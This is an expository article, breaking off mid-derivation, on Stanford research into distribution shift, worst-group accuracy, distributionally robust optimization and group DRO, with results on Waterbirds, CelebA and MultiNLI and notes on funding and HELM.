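# From WILDS and distributionally robust optimization to HELM: robustness research at Stanford, 2018 to 2026

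## Distribution shift, average accuracy and the worst-off group

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Developers may, for instance, train a tumour detector on slides from a few hospitals and then use it at another hospital, where the laboratory stains tissue differently. A model is robust to a shift if it still performs well under that shift. From 2018, researchers around Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, developed training methods and tests for this problem, paying particular attention to the groups of data on which models perform worst. In 2021 many of them turned to foundation models, which are trained on broad data at scale and can be adapted to many tasks. They then turned to HELM, a framework for evaluating language models on many tests at once.

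### Average and worst-group accuracy

In the usual formal setup, training examples come from one probability distribution, the training distribution, and the examples a model handles later come from another, the test distribution. Each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, such as the species in it. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines distribution shift as a difference between the training and test joint distributions of x and y.

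Standard training is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). It searches for the model f with the smallest average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss function ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. Every example has equal weight, so a model can do badly on a kind of example that makes up 5% of the data while raising the average loss only slightly.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs of birds. In 950 of them the bird is in front of its usual background, a waterbird at sea or a landbird in a wood. The other 50 show waterbirds on land or landbirds over water. Two invented models score as follows:

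| | Usual background (950) | Unusual background (50) | Average | Average if both groups were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 60% | 96.1% | 79% |
| Model B | 94% | 90% | 93.8% | 92% |

Anyone who compares the averages on the 1,000 photographs will choose model A, even though it gets two in five of the unusual ones wrong. The ranking reverses once unusual photographs make up more than about 12% of the total, which cannot be inferred from the 96.1% average alone.

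Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, here 60% for model A and 90% for model B. It matters even to someone with no special concern for the rare group, because it is a lower bound on the model's accuracy for any mixture of the two groups. Accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the two group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lower one. Group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss of the worst group, relies on the same arithmetic. The bound holds only if the examples within each group stay the same and no new group appears.

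The invented numbers are close to real ones. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing birds from one collection of photographs on backgrounds from another. It has four groups (two kinds of bird, two kinds of background), and only 56 of its 4,795 training images (1.2%) show waterbirds on land. A standard image network trained with ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on new images on average, but 60.0% on the worst group. A model can misclassify 40% of a group that small and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy. The network had classified all its training images correctly, including the rare ones, so its results on the training data did not reveal the problem.

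Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in two datasets that other researchers had collected. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark, ERM had an average accuracy of 94.8% but only 41.1% on the worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing. On pairs of sentences, where the model had to decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%.

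### Kinds of shift

The models in these cases relied on spurious correlations, features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. Examples are water behind a bird and, in the sentence pairs, words such as "never" and "nobody". The crowd workers who wrote the training sentences tended to use these words in contradictions, so a model could score well by spotting negation without comparing the sentences. Sagawa and colleagues formed one group for each combination of label and suspect feature, so that the examples where the shortcut fails were grouped separately. This method required knowing or guessing the shortcut beforehand.

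A spurious correlation is a reason a model fails on a group, while the terms subpopulation shift and domain generalization describe how the test data differ from the training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts met in practice, treats all data as a mixture of domains, P = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + qₘPₘ. Each Pₖ is the distribution of one domain (a hospital, a region, a demographic group), and each weight qₖ is that domain's share.

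In a subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data also occurs in the training data, and only the proportions change. Researchers usually judge a model by its error on the worst domain. One WILDS task is to detect toxic comments on news articles, and a model has to do well on comments that mention any of eight demographic identities, some of them rare in training. Domain generalization is the task of doing well on domains that were absent from training, such as a new hospital or a new wildlife camera, and researchers typically measure it by the average error over the new domains. Some problems combine the two. In a satellite image task from Koh and colleagues, a classifier has to work on images from later years than those in its training data and do equally well in every region of the world, though far fewer training images come from Africa than from the Americas.

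Under a subpopulation shift, the training set already contains the group on which the model may do badly, so a training method can give that group more weight. This isn't possible for an unseen hospital, because the training set has no data from it. The method has to rely on patterns that stay constant across the training hospitals, and those patterns may not hold in the new one. Worst-group accuracy on the known groups therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy at a new hospital.

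Two other problems are also called robustness. An adversarial example is an input that an opponent has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues noted in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that most research on adversarial examples allows the opponent only small changes, within a fixed mathematical distance of the original. Researchers in this area and in worst-group training both speak of a "worst case", but the former look for it among small alterations of a single input, and the latter among whole groups of ordinary, unaltered inputs. For example, a picture of a waterbird in a wood differs from one of a waterbird at sea by more than a small alteration. Hendrycks and colleagues put adversaries and rare events under separate headings, but allowed that work on one might help with the other.

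In tests with synthetic corruptions, the researcher applies an automatic change to the test inputs; the dataset ImageNet-C, for example, adds noise to photographs. These tests involve no opponent and usually don't single out a group. They are easy to run and control, and they isolate one cause at a time. Koh and colleagues doubted that success on them carries over to real shifts. They cited earlier findings that models can withstand image corruptions and still fail on photographs from a different dataset, and that a method that helped on a standard vision dataset consistently did harm on real satellite images. They also class Waterbirds as synthetic, because its makers chose the backgrounds. Its subpopulation shift is therefore useful for studying a mechanism but less useful for predicting how a model will perform in a setting such as a hospital.

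### Why it counted as AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named robustness to distributional shift as one of five research problems. Its six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford, were concerned with accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The other four problems were negative side effects, reward hacking (satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose), oversight that takes too many resources to carry out often, and harmful exploration.

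The paper's argument is mainly about errors that go unnoticed. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident. A medical classifier may be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that no human reviews the case. The paper also describes a hypothetical agent that overloads the power grid because it wrongly concludes that a region is short of electricity. Safety checks that depend on a trained model can fail in the same way.

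Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a model trained on one distribution, p₀, and used on another, p*, to often perform well on p* and to detect when it is performing badly. Worst-group accuracy measures only the first of these. The second is closer to calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

They also explained why importance weighting, the textbook remedy, was not enough. It weights each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), so a kind of input twice as common in use as in training counts double. This requires knowing the distribution of inputs the model will receive. It also assumes that the relation between input and label stays the same, which nobody can test without labels from the new distribution. The estimates become very unstable when the two distributions are far apart. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the worst expected loss over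 a set of possible distributions, so the developer has to choose that set but does not have to forecast p*.

Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues put robustness first among their four open problems in machine-learning safety. They argued that very large datasets had not solved it, pointing out that driving systems with petabytes of road data still failed in rare situations, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down.

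Jacob Steinhardt, an author of both papers, is a clear personal link between this agenda and Liang's group, though the link does not lead directly to worst-group training. In 2016 he was Liang's doctoral student and the only Stanford author of *Concrete Problems*. His student web page listed "machine learning with contracts" as one of his main directions, meaning guarantees about a model that hold across many input distributions. *Concrete Problems* has a passage on the same idea, with the complaint that most systems implicitly guarantee only that they work if the training and test distributions are identical. Steinhardt's thesis, *Robust learning* (2018), instead studied how to learn from data that contain outliers, and several of his papers with Liang concern adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

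Much the same is true of the funding. In a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that four of the paper's authors were technical advisors to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and that the paper showed what research the organization would most like to fund. In May 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and three graduate students to work on "AI safety and alignment". According to its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, Liang planned to begin with some of four topics: robustness against adversarial attacks, verification of machine-learning systems, models that know what they do not know, and the use of natural language to specify goals. The list includes neither distribution shift nor the worst-off group. The closest topic is the third, which matches the other half of what Amodei and colleagues had asked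 for.

Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems were most promising, and chose to keep the grant's agenda open. Sagawa and colleagues and Koh and colleagues both acknowledge funding from an Open Philanthropy award, and Koh and colleagues also acknowledge the US National Science Foundation. Neither paper gives a date for the award, but the 2017 grant ran until July 2021, which is consistent with both. Money for AI safety therefore seems to have helped pay for worst-group research, though the funder does not seem to have ordered it. Sagawa and colleagues wrote in their introduction that they were motivated by equity between groups and the unreliability of models that depend on spurious correlations.

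The funding continued after the research changed subject. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) recommended another $1.5 million over three years for Liang's work on safety and alignment. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Language Model Evaluations* lists a further $250,000 in April 2023 for an additional engineer on HELM, again under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI.

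HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under the *Maintenance Mode Policy* of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), volunteers keep the software and leaderboards available but add no features or new results. Between the first papers on the worst-off group and that date, researchers kept some concerns about robustness through each change of subject and dropped others. Which did they keep and which did they drop, did anyone announce it when a concern was dropped, and were the reasons sound?

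The main works, by date:

- **2018:** *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, by Hashimoto, Liang and others, on DRO without group labels
- **2019:** group DRO and the Waterbirds dataset, by Sagawa and colleagues
- **December 2020:** WILDS, ten datasets with shifts from practice, by Koh and colleagues
- **August 2021:** *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the report with which CRFM introduced its subject
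- **November 2022:** *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the original HELM
- **May 2023:** *DoReMi*, which uses group DRO to choose the mixture of training data for language models
- **December 2023:** HELM Lite, a smaller successor to the 2022 benchmark
- **December 2025:** HELM Arabic, from Stanford CRFM
- **June 2026:** maintenance mode

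## Training for the worst case, 2018 to 2019

### Users who leave

Liang's lab began with the case where nobody has labelled the groups. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, considered services, such as speech recognizers, that operators keep retraining on user data. Operators rarely record a user's accent or ethnicity, and may not know in advance which differences between users will matter. ERM gives the most weight to whatever is common in the training data, so the recognizer makes more errors for speakers with rare accents. If those speakers stop using the service, the next training set contains fewer examples of their accents, and the next model may recognize them even less well.

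Hashimoto and colleagues described this with a simple equation. In a given round, group k has λₖ users, and the model's average loss on them is Rₖ. A fraction ν(Rₖ) of the users stay, where ν falls as the loss rises, and bₖ new users arrive:

λₖ (next round) = λₖ · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Suppose that in each round, two groups each gain 1,000 new users and lose a fraction of their existing users equal to the group's error rate. If the error rates stay at 10% and 30%, the groups settle at 10,000 and about 3,300 users, where departures equal arrivals. The second group then makes up half of the new users but only a quarter of the training data. In practice its error rate would probably rise further, since ERM would fit the next model to this unbalanced data.

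A model that initially treats two groups equally can still come to favour one as users leave. Suppose half of the users have the value −1 and half the value 1, and the model must give everyone a single estimate, with squared error as its loss. The estimate 0 gives both groups the same loss. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that this balance is unstable if a fraction e^(−loss) of the users stay. Once one group is slightly larger, the estimate moves towards it, more of the other group's users leave, and the estimate ends up at the mean of a single group. In a simulated classification task, where one classifier could have served two equally large groups well, ERM began with similar accuracy on both, but in most runs its accuracy on one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

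### A ball around the training data

To protect groups without labels, Hashimoto and colleagues minimized the worst expected loss over all distributions close to the training distribution P. Each such distribution Q is a reweighting of P, in which an example z counts w(z) = Q(z)/P(z) times as much as before. The chi-squared divergence measures how uneven the weights are:

D(Q‖P) = E_P[(w − 1)²]

It is zero when Q equals P. The distributions with a divergence of at most r form a "ball" around P, and the training objective is the largest expected loss in that ball:

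R_dro(θ; r) = max E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] over all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. Nothing in the formula refers to a group.

R_dro limits the loss of unlabelled groups because each group's distribution is a reweighting of P. If a group makes up a share α of the data, no example counts more than 1/α times in that reweighting. For a group no larger than half of the data, the divergence from P is therefore at most (1/α − 1)². The group's distribution lies inside the ball of that radius, so its expected loss cannot exceed R_dro. The operator doesn't need to know who belongs to each group, only a lower bound on the smallest group's share. With a bound of 10%, the radius is (10 − 1)² = 81, and a low R_dro means a low expected loss for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the data.

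A maximum over infinitely many distributions looks hard to compute, but it has an equivalent form, its dual, with a single extra number η:

R_dro(θ; r) = min over η of { C · √(E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]) + η }, with C = √(1 + r)

The notation (ℓ − η)₊ means the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. The upper bound in the equivalence has a short proof. Since the weights average to 1, E_Q[ℓ] = η + E_P[w(ℓ − η)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most η + √(E_P[w²]) · √(E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]), and E_P[w²] is at most 1 + r inside the ball. John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong proved the full result in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018). Hashimoto and colleagues include an extra factor of 2 in front of r, which loosens the bound but leaves it valid. The value of C given here matches the one in *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021).

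Training on the dual weights each example's gradient in proportion to how far its loss exceeds η. Examples with a loss below η have no effect. A developer can fix η, train with gradient descent on the average of (ℓ − η)₊², and repeat for other values of η. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrated the effect by estimating a single number for two groups centred on −1 and 1, the second of which made up 10% of the data. With absolute error as the loss, ERM returned about −1, the centre of the majority. The worst-case objective gave a value close to 0, midway between the two centres.

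They also proved that if R_dro stays low enough in every round of repeated training, no group's share ever falls below the chosen bound. The required level depends on how users react to errors, which the operator does not know, and the researchers conceded that the condition is hard to verify. In their simulation, the method kept both groups at about 80% accuracy. Even a group that made up only 1% of the data got 75%.

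A second experiment involved people. The researchers trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, which earlier work had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American and Standard American English. They varied the proportions of the two dialects and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to retype tweets with one of the systems. The workers then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would use such a system again. The researchers used about 1,000 responses to calculate how user numbers would change over time. For the African-American English tweets, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slight losses on the other tweets. This evidence is weaker than a trial with real users, because the researchers assigned the dialect of the tweets each worker retyped and did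 not observe anyone leaving a service.

Hashimoto and colleagues justified their aim with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which calls for maximizing the welfare of the worst-off group. Open Philanthropy funded this work too, but the paper presents it as a matter of fairness and does not mention AI safety.

### Why the ball can be too cautious

The ball contains every group of sufficient size, but it also contains many distributions that correspond to no group. A distribution that puts all its weight evenly on a fraction p of the data has a divergence from P of 1/p − 1. At a radius of 81, p can be as small as 1/82, so the worst case may consist of the 1.2% of examples with the highest loss, although the developer wanted to protect groups of 10%. Part of this gap arises because the radius is larger than necessary. A radius of 1/α − 1, or 9 in this case, already includes every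 group that makes up a share α of the data. But even with the smaller radius, the worst tenth of the examples may have nothing in common except that the model gets them wrong.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that this does not achieve its purpose in classification. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst distribution in the ball gives more weight to the wrong answers, wherever they occur. For the chi-squared ball and a model with error rate e, the worst-case error is e + √(r · e(1 − e)), up to a maximum of 100%. Below that maximum, and for a given r, the worst-case error depends only on e and rises with it, so the model with the lowest worst-case error is also the one with the lowest average error, which is already the goal of ERM. With r = 81, every model that errs on more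 than 1.2% of examples has a worst-case error of 100%, so the measure does not distinguish between them.

This argument does not apply directly to the smoother losses that developers use in training. For these, Hu and colleagues showed that training on the ball amounts to ERM with a steeper loss function, which reacts more strongly to outliers. They ran twelve comparisons on eight datasets, with linear models and a ball that uses another measure of divergence. Training on the ball had a higher average error than ERM in all twelve. In nine, it also had a higher error after the proportions of classes or subclasses had shifted in the least favourable way, which is the kind of shift the method is meant to handle.

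The problem is worse when the outcome is partly random, as with whether a defendant will reoffend. Some examples then have a high loss only because an unlikely outcome occurred. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, pointed out that the ball allows these examples to form a "group" of their own. They proposed varying only the distribution of the inputs x and keeping the relation between x and the label y fixed, so that the worst case has to be a set of inputs that are hard on average.

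Wrong labels have the same effect. In experiments on a dataset for predicting reoffending, Zhai and colleagues found that training on the ball was less accurate than ERM, both on average and on the worst demographic group, and that its accuracy jumped up and down during training. After they removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training examples, the method became accurate and stable. When they flipped a fifth of the remaining labels, it became inaccurate and unstable again. Removing the hardest examples is risky because mislabelled examples and members of a group that the model serves badly can both have a high loss. Hashimoto and colleagues had already left open whether any algorithm could protect unknown groups and resist outliers at once. They also advised against using their method for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, where the worst-off examples it finds may not match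 the groups that have suffered from discrimination.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues suggested letting users define the groups and allowing only the proportions of those groups to vary. A change in these proportions is called a subpopulation shift, and group DRO uses the same restriction.

### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues gave up on protecting groups without labels. They assumed the developer knows the group g of every training example, but not of the examples the model is later used on. Hu and colleagues had applied this idea to changes in class frequency, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and Liang, three of the four authors, had already used it for language models trained on text from several sources. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large networks that can fit their whole training set.

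Let P₁, …, Pₘ be the distributions of the m groups. The set of possible test distributions contains all their mixtures, q₁P₁ + … + qₘPₘ, where the weights q are at least zero and add up to 1. As with accuracy, the worst mixture is the one with all its weight on the worst group, so the objective reduces to

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; (x, y))], with (x, y) drawn from P_g

Taking gradient steps on whichever group is currently worst would be the obvious way to solve this, but the worst group can change from one step to the next. Sagawa and colleagues reported that an earlier algorithm, which picked out the worst group at each step, was sometimes unstable. Their own algorithm changes the weights gradually. It starts with some parameters θ and, typically, equal weights q, and then repeats these steps:

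1. Choose a group g at random, each with the same probability, and draw an example (x, y) from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on the example and multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q · ℓ), where η_q is a step size. The higher the loss, the more the weight grows.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ, where η_θ is a second step size.

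In a small invented example, the model is a single number θ, used as the prediction for everyone. The right answer is 0 in group A and 1 in group B, the loss is the squared error, and A makes up 95% of the data. ERM gives the average answer, θ = 0.05, with a loss of 0.0025 for group A and 0.90 for group B. Group DRO then starts from θ = 0.05, with equal group weights, η_q = 1 and η_θ = 0.2.

Suppose that the first draw comes from group B. Its loss is (0.05 − 1)² ≈ 0.90, so its weight grows from 0.5 to 0.5 · e^0.90 ≈ 1.23. After division by the new sum, 1.73, group B has a weight of 0.71 and group A one of 0.29. The gradient is 2 · (0.05 − 1) = −1.9, so θ becomes 0.05 + 0.2 · 0.71 · 1.9 ≈ 0.32. Two more draws, from A and then from B, give:

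| Update | Group drawn | Loss on the example | New weight of A | New weight of B | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | B | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 2 | A | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 3 | B | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

After three updates, both groups have a loss of about 0.25, close to the lowest possible worst-group loss, which occurs at θ = 0.5. Group B still has most of the weight, so θ will tend to overshoot 0.5 until the losses in group A have raised A's weight again.

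Because of such swings, the convergence result concerns the average of θ over all T steps. Let ε_T be the amount by which the worst-group expected loss at this average exceeds the lowest achievable value. Sagawa and colleagues proved that

E[ε_T] ≤ 2m · √(10 · (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T)

where B_Θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps, and so, roughly, does keeping it constant when the number of groups doubles. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, later improved the dependence on the number of groups by a factor of about √m. Their algorithms draw groups in proportion to their current weights instead of uniformly. They also proved that no method can do better than the best of these by more than a constant factor.

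The result requires a convex loss, which has no local minimum other than the global one, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. For networks, Sagawa and colleagues could only report that the algorithm behaved well in their experiments. The algorithm took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

### Birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues ran their three main experiments on these groups:

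| Dataset | Label | Suspect feature | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | male or female | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation word present or absent | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word (0.7%) |

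In the Waterbirds dataset, seabirds and waterfowl such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards were labeled waterbirds, and all other birds were labeled landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appeared in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. Average accuracy was the mean of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training set.

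They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the photographs, and the language model BERT on the sentences. They did so with the usual settings and also with stronger regularization, a general name for measures that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. One such measure is an ℓ2 penalty, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss and so favours small parameters. The usual value of λ for ResNet-50 is 0.0001; Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Another measure is early stopping. They trained the image networks for a single pass through the data instead of 300 passes (Waterbirds) or 50 (CelebA), and BERT for three passes instead of 20. A stronger penalty did not help BERT. The results on new examples were:

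| Training | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | Waterbirds | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
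| | CelebA | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

### Nothing left to reweight

With the usual settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and hardly any on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues traced this to the models' near-perfect fit to the training data, which left the loss close to zero in every group. A model with zero loss in every group minimizes both the average and the worst-group loss, so the same solution is optimal for ERM and group DRO.

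The algorithm's steps lead to the same conclusion. If the loss on an example is zero, its group's weight is multiplied by e⁰ = 1, so it doesn't grow, and the gradient is also zero.

Strong regularization changes this by preventing the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so the objective determines where the errors fall. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM classified 97.6% of the training images correctly but only 35.7% of those in its worst group. Group DRO reached 97.5% even in its worst group. Regularization also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so the advantage carried over to new photographs. The improvement required both regularization and group DRO. When ERM was used with early stopping, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 6.7%.

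That fall makes some comparisons in the table misleading. Between ERM and group DRO, both with early stopping, the difference on Waterbirds is 79 points, but nobody who cared about the worst group would train ERM that way. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tuned each method separately, choosing the penalty and the stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They included a simpler rival, which draws examples from every group equally often and otherwise trains as usual. In each cell, average accuracy comes first and worst-group accuracy second:

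| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO beats ERM on the worst group by 28, 41 and 11 points, in line with the paper's headline figure of 10 to 40 points, but lowers average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. On the two image datasets, however, equal sampling achieves most of the gain. The min-max objective adds only 3 points on Waterbirds and 6 on CelebA, which is small given standard errors of 1 to 3 points in each figure. The case for adapting the weights during training rests mainly on MultiNLI, where equal sampling does slightly worse than ERM. The paper's explanation is that some groups are harder to fit than others, so weights based only on group size can overemphasize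 one group at the expense of the rest.

They backed this up with theory. If the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights always gives the group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, they constructed an example with two data points in which no fixed weights give that solution.

Even with the strong penalty, models overfit small groups. In the smallest Waterbirds group, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's number of training examples and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training reduces the small group's loss further. The change raised worst-group accuracy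 on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

### How far the finding holds

Sagawa and colleagues wrote that group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy without stronger regularization, yet in their results it scored 76.9% on Waterbirds with the usual settings, 17 points more than ERM. This does not seem to be a fluke, since *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) reports a similar figure from a rerun with the same weak and strong penalties. Worst-group accuracy in the rerun rose from 76.5% with the weak penalty to 84.2% with the strong one on Waterbirds, and from 42.0% to 85.4% on CelebA. Strong regularization thus accounts for the whole gain over ERM on CelebA but less than half of it on Waterbirds. Perhaps the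 group weights still influence which solution a network approaches before its losses vanish.

In simpler models, weighting the training examples does not change the solution that training reaches when it fits every example. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, considered linear models with more parameters than training examples and squared error as the loss. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters. Weights change the multiples, but the parameters can still move only in directions that are combinations of those inputs. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one of the parameter settings reachable in this way fits every example. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at the same solution as ERM.

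Zhai and colleagues extended the result to extremely wide networks. They also showed that a weak ℓ2 penalty doesn't help. If the training loss still falls below a small number ε, the model's predictions differ from those of ERM by at most the order of √ε. The example weights can matter only if the penalty is strong enough to keep the model from fitting the training data closely. This supports the main finding of 2019, but only for idealized networks that train for an unlimited time, unlike ResNet-50 on Waterbirds.

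The experiments also used information that a developer may not have. Group DRO's performance depends on the penalty strength, the stopping point and C, which Sagawa and colleagues chose by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. For Waterbirds, the validation set was far more balanced than the training set. They warned that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier.

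Errors in choosing the groups did less damage. One test on CelebA replaced the feature "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant features, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups instead of 4. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. The substitute was closely related to the true feature, so the test does not show what happens when nobody has suspected the shortcut. Methods that don't use group labels during training soon followed.

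Group DRO is still a common point of comparison. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares it with a method that retrains only a network's last layer on a small balanced dataset. Group DRO generally corrected shortcuts better but took longer to train. On one artificial dataset, the network afterwards correctly classified about half of the minority examples it had previously got wrong, but its accuracy on the majority groups fell.

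It also protects only against changes in the proportions of the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped noticeably.

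## What worst-group training could and could not do, 2020 to 2022

Group DRO works best with strong regularization, because a network that fits every training example perfectly has no loss left to reweight. Making the network smaller also keeps it from fitting the training data too closely. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested whether larger models do worse on minority groups. Overparameterization means making a model larger than it needs to be to classify all its training examples correctly, and it usually lowers the average error on new data.

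### Larger models and minority groups

For simplicity, the researchers replaced group DRO with reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by 1/p, where p is the share of the example's group in the training data, so that every group counts equally. On CelebA they trained a small image network, ResNet-10, and increased its width from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they left a pretrained network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on 1 to 10,000 random features computed from the network's output.

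| Dataset | Model | Worst group, training images | Worst group, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | width 1 | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA | large enough to fit all training images | 100% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 90 features | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | large enough to fit all training images | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Average accuracy rose with model size on both datasets. With ERM, worst-group accuracy was below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds at every size. Reweighting greatly helped the small models, but most or all of that gain disappeared as the models grew.

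The large models classified even the rare training images correctly, but did worst on new images from the same groups. Sagawa and colleagues called this memorizing, meaning that the model fits an example using details specific to it that don't help with other examples. A model that fits all its training data has to memorize every example that its general rule gets wrong. They hypothesized that training tends towards solutions that need little memorization.

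Suppose that 950 of 1,000 photographs show birds on their usual background, and that the bird is clear enough to identify in 90% of the photographs. A model that relies on the background has to memorize the 50 photographs with unusual backgrounds, while one that relies on the bird has to memorize the 100 in which the bird is unclear. Relying on the background therefore takes less memorization, although it fails on new birds in unusual places. Reweighting doesn't change these numbers, because it only changes how much each photograph counts. If the developer discards 900 of the photographs with usual backgrounds, however, 50 of each kind remain. A model that relies on the background still has to memorize 50 photographs, but one that relies on the bird now has to memorize only 10.

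The researchers proved a version of this for a linear classifier. Its inputs are a core feature that depends on the label, a spurious feature that depends on the background, and N features of pure noise. When N is large, the classifier can fit a single example by putting weight on that example's noise, with almost no effect on its other predictions. Among all classifiers that fit the training data with a given margin, logistic regression without regularization tends towards the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters, ‖w‖². This holds with or without reweighting. Each memorized example adds to the sum:

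- some classifier that uses the spurious feature and ignores the core feature has ‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ · n_min / σ²
- every classifier that uses the core feature and ignores the spurious feature has ‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ · n / σ²

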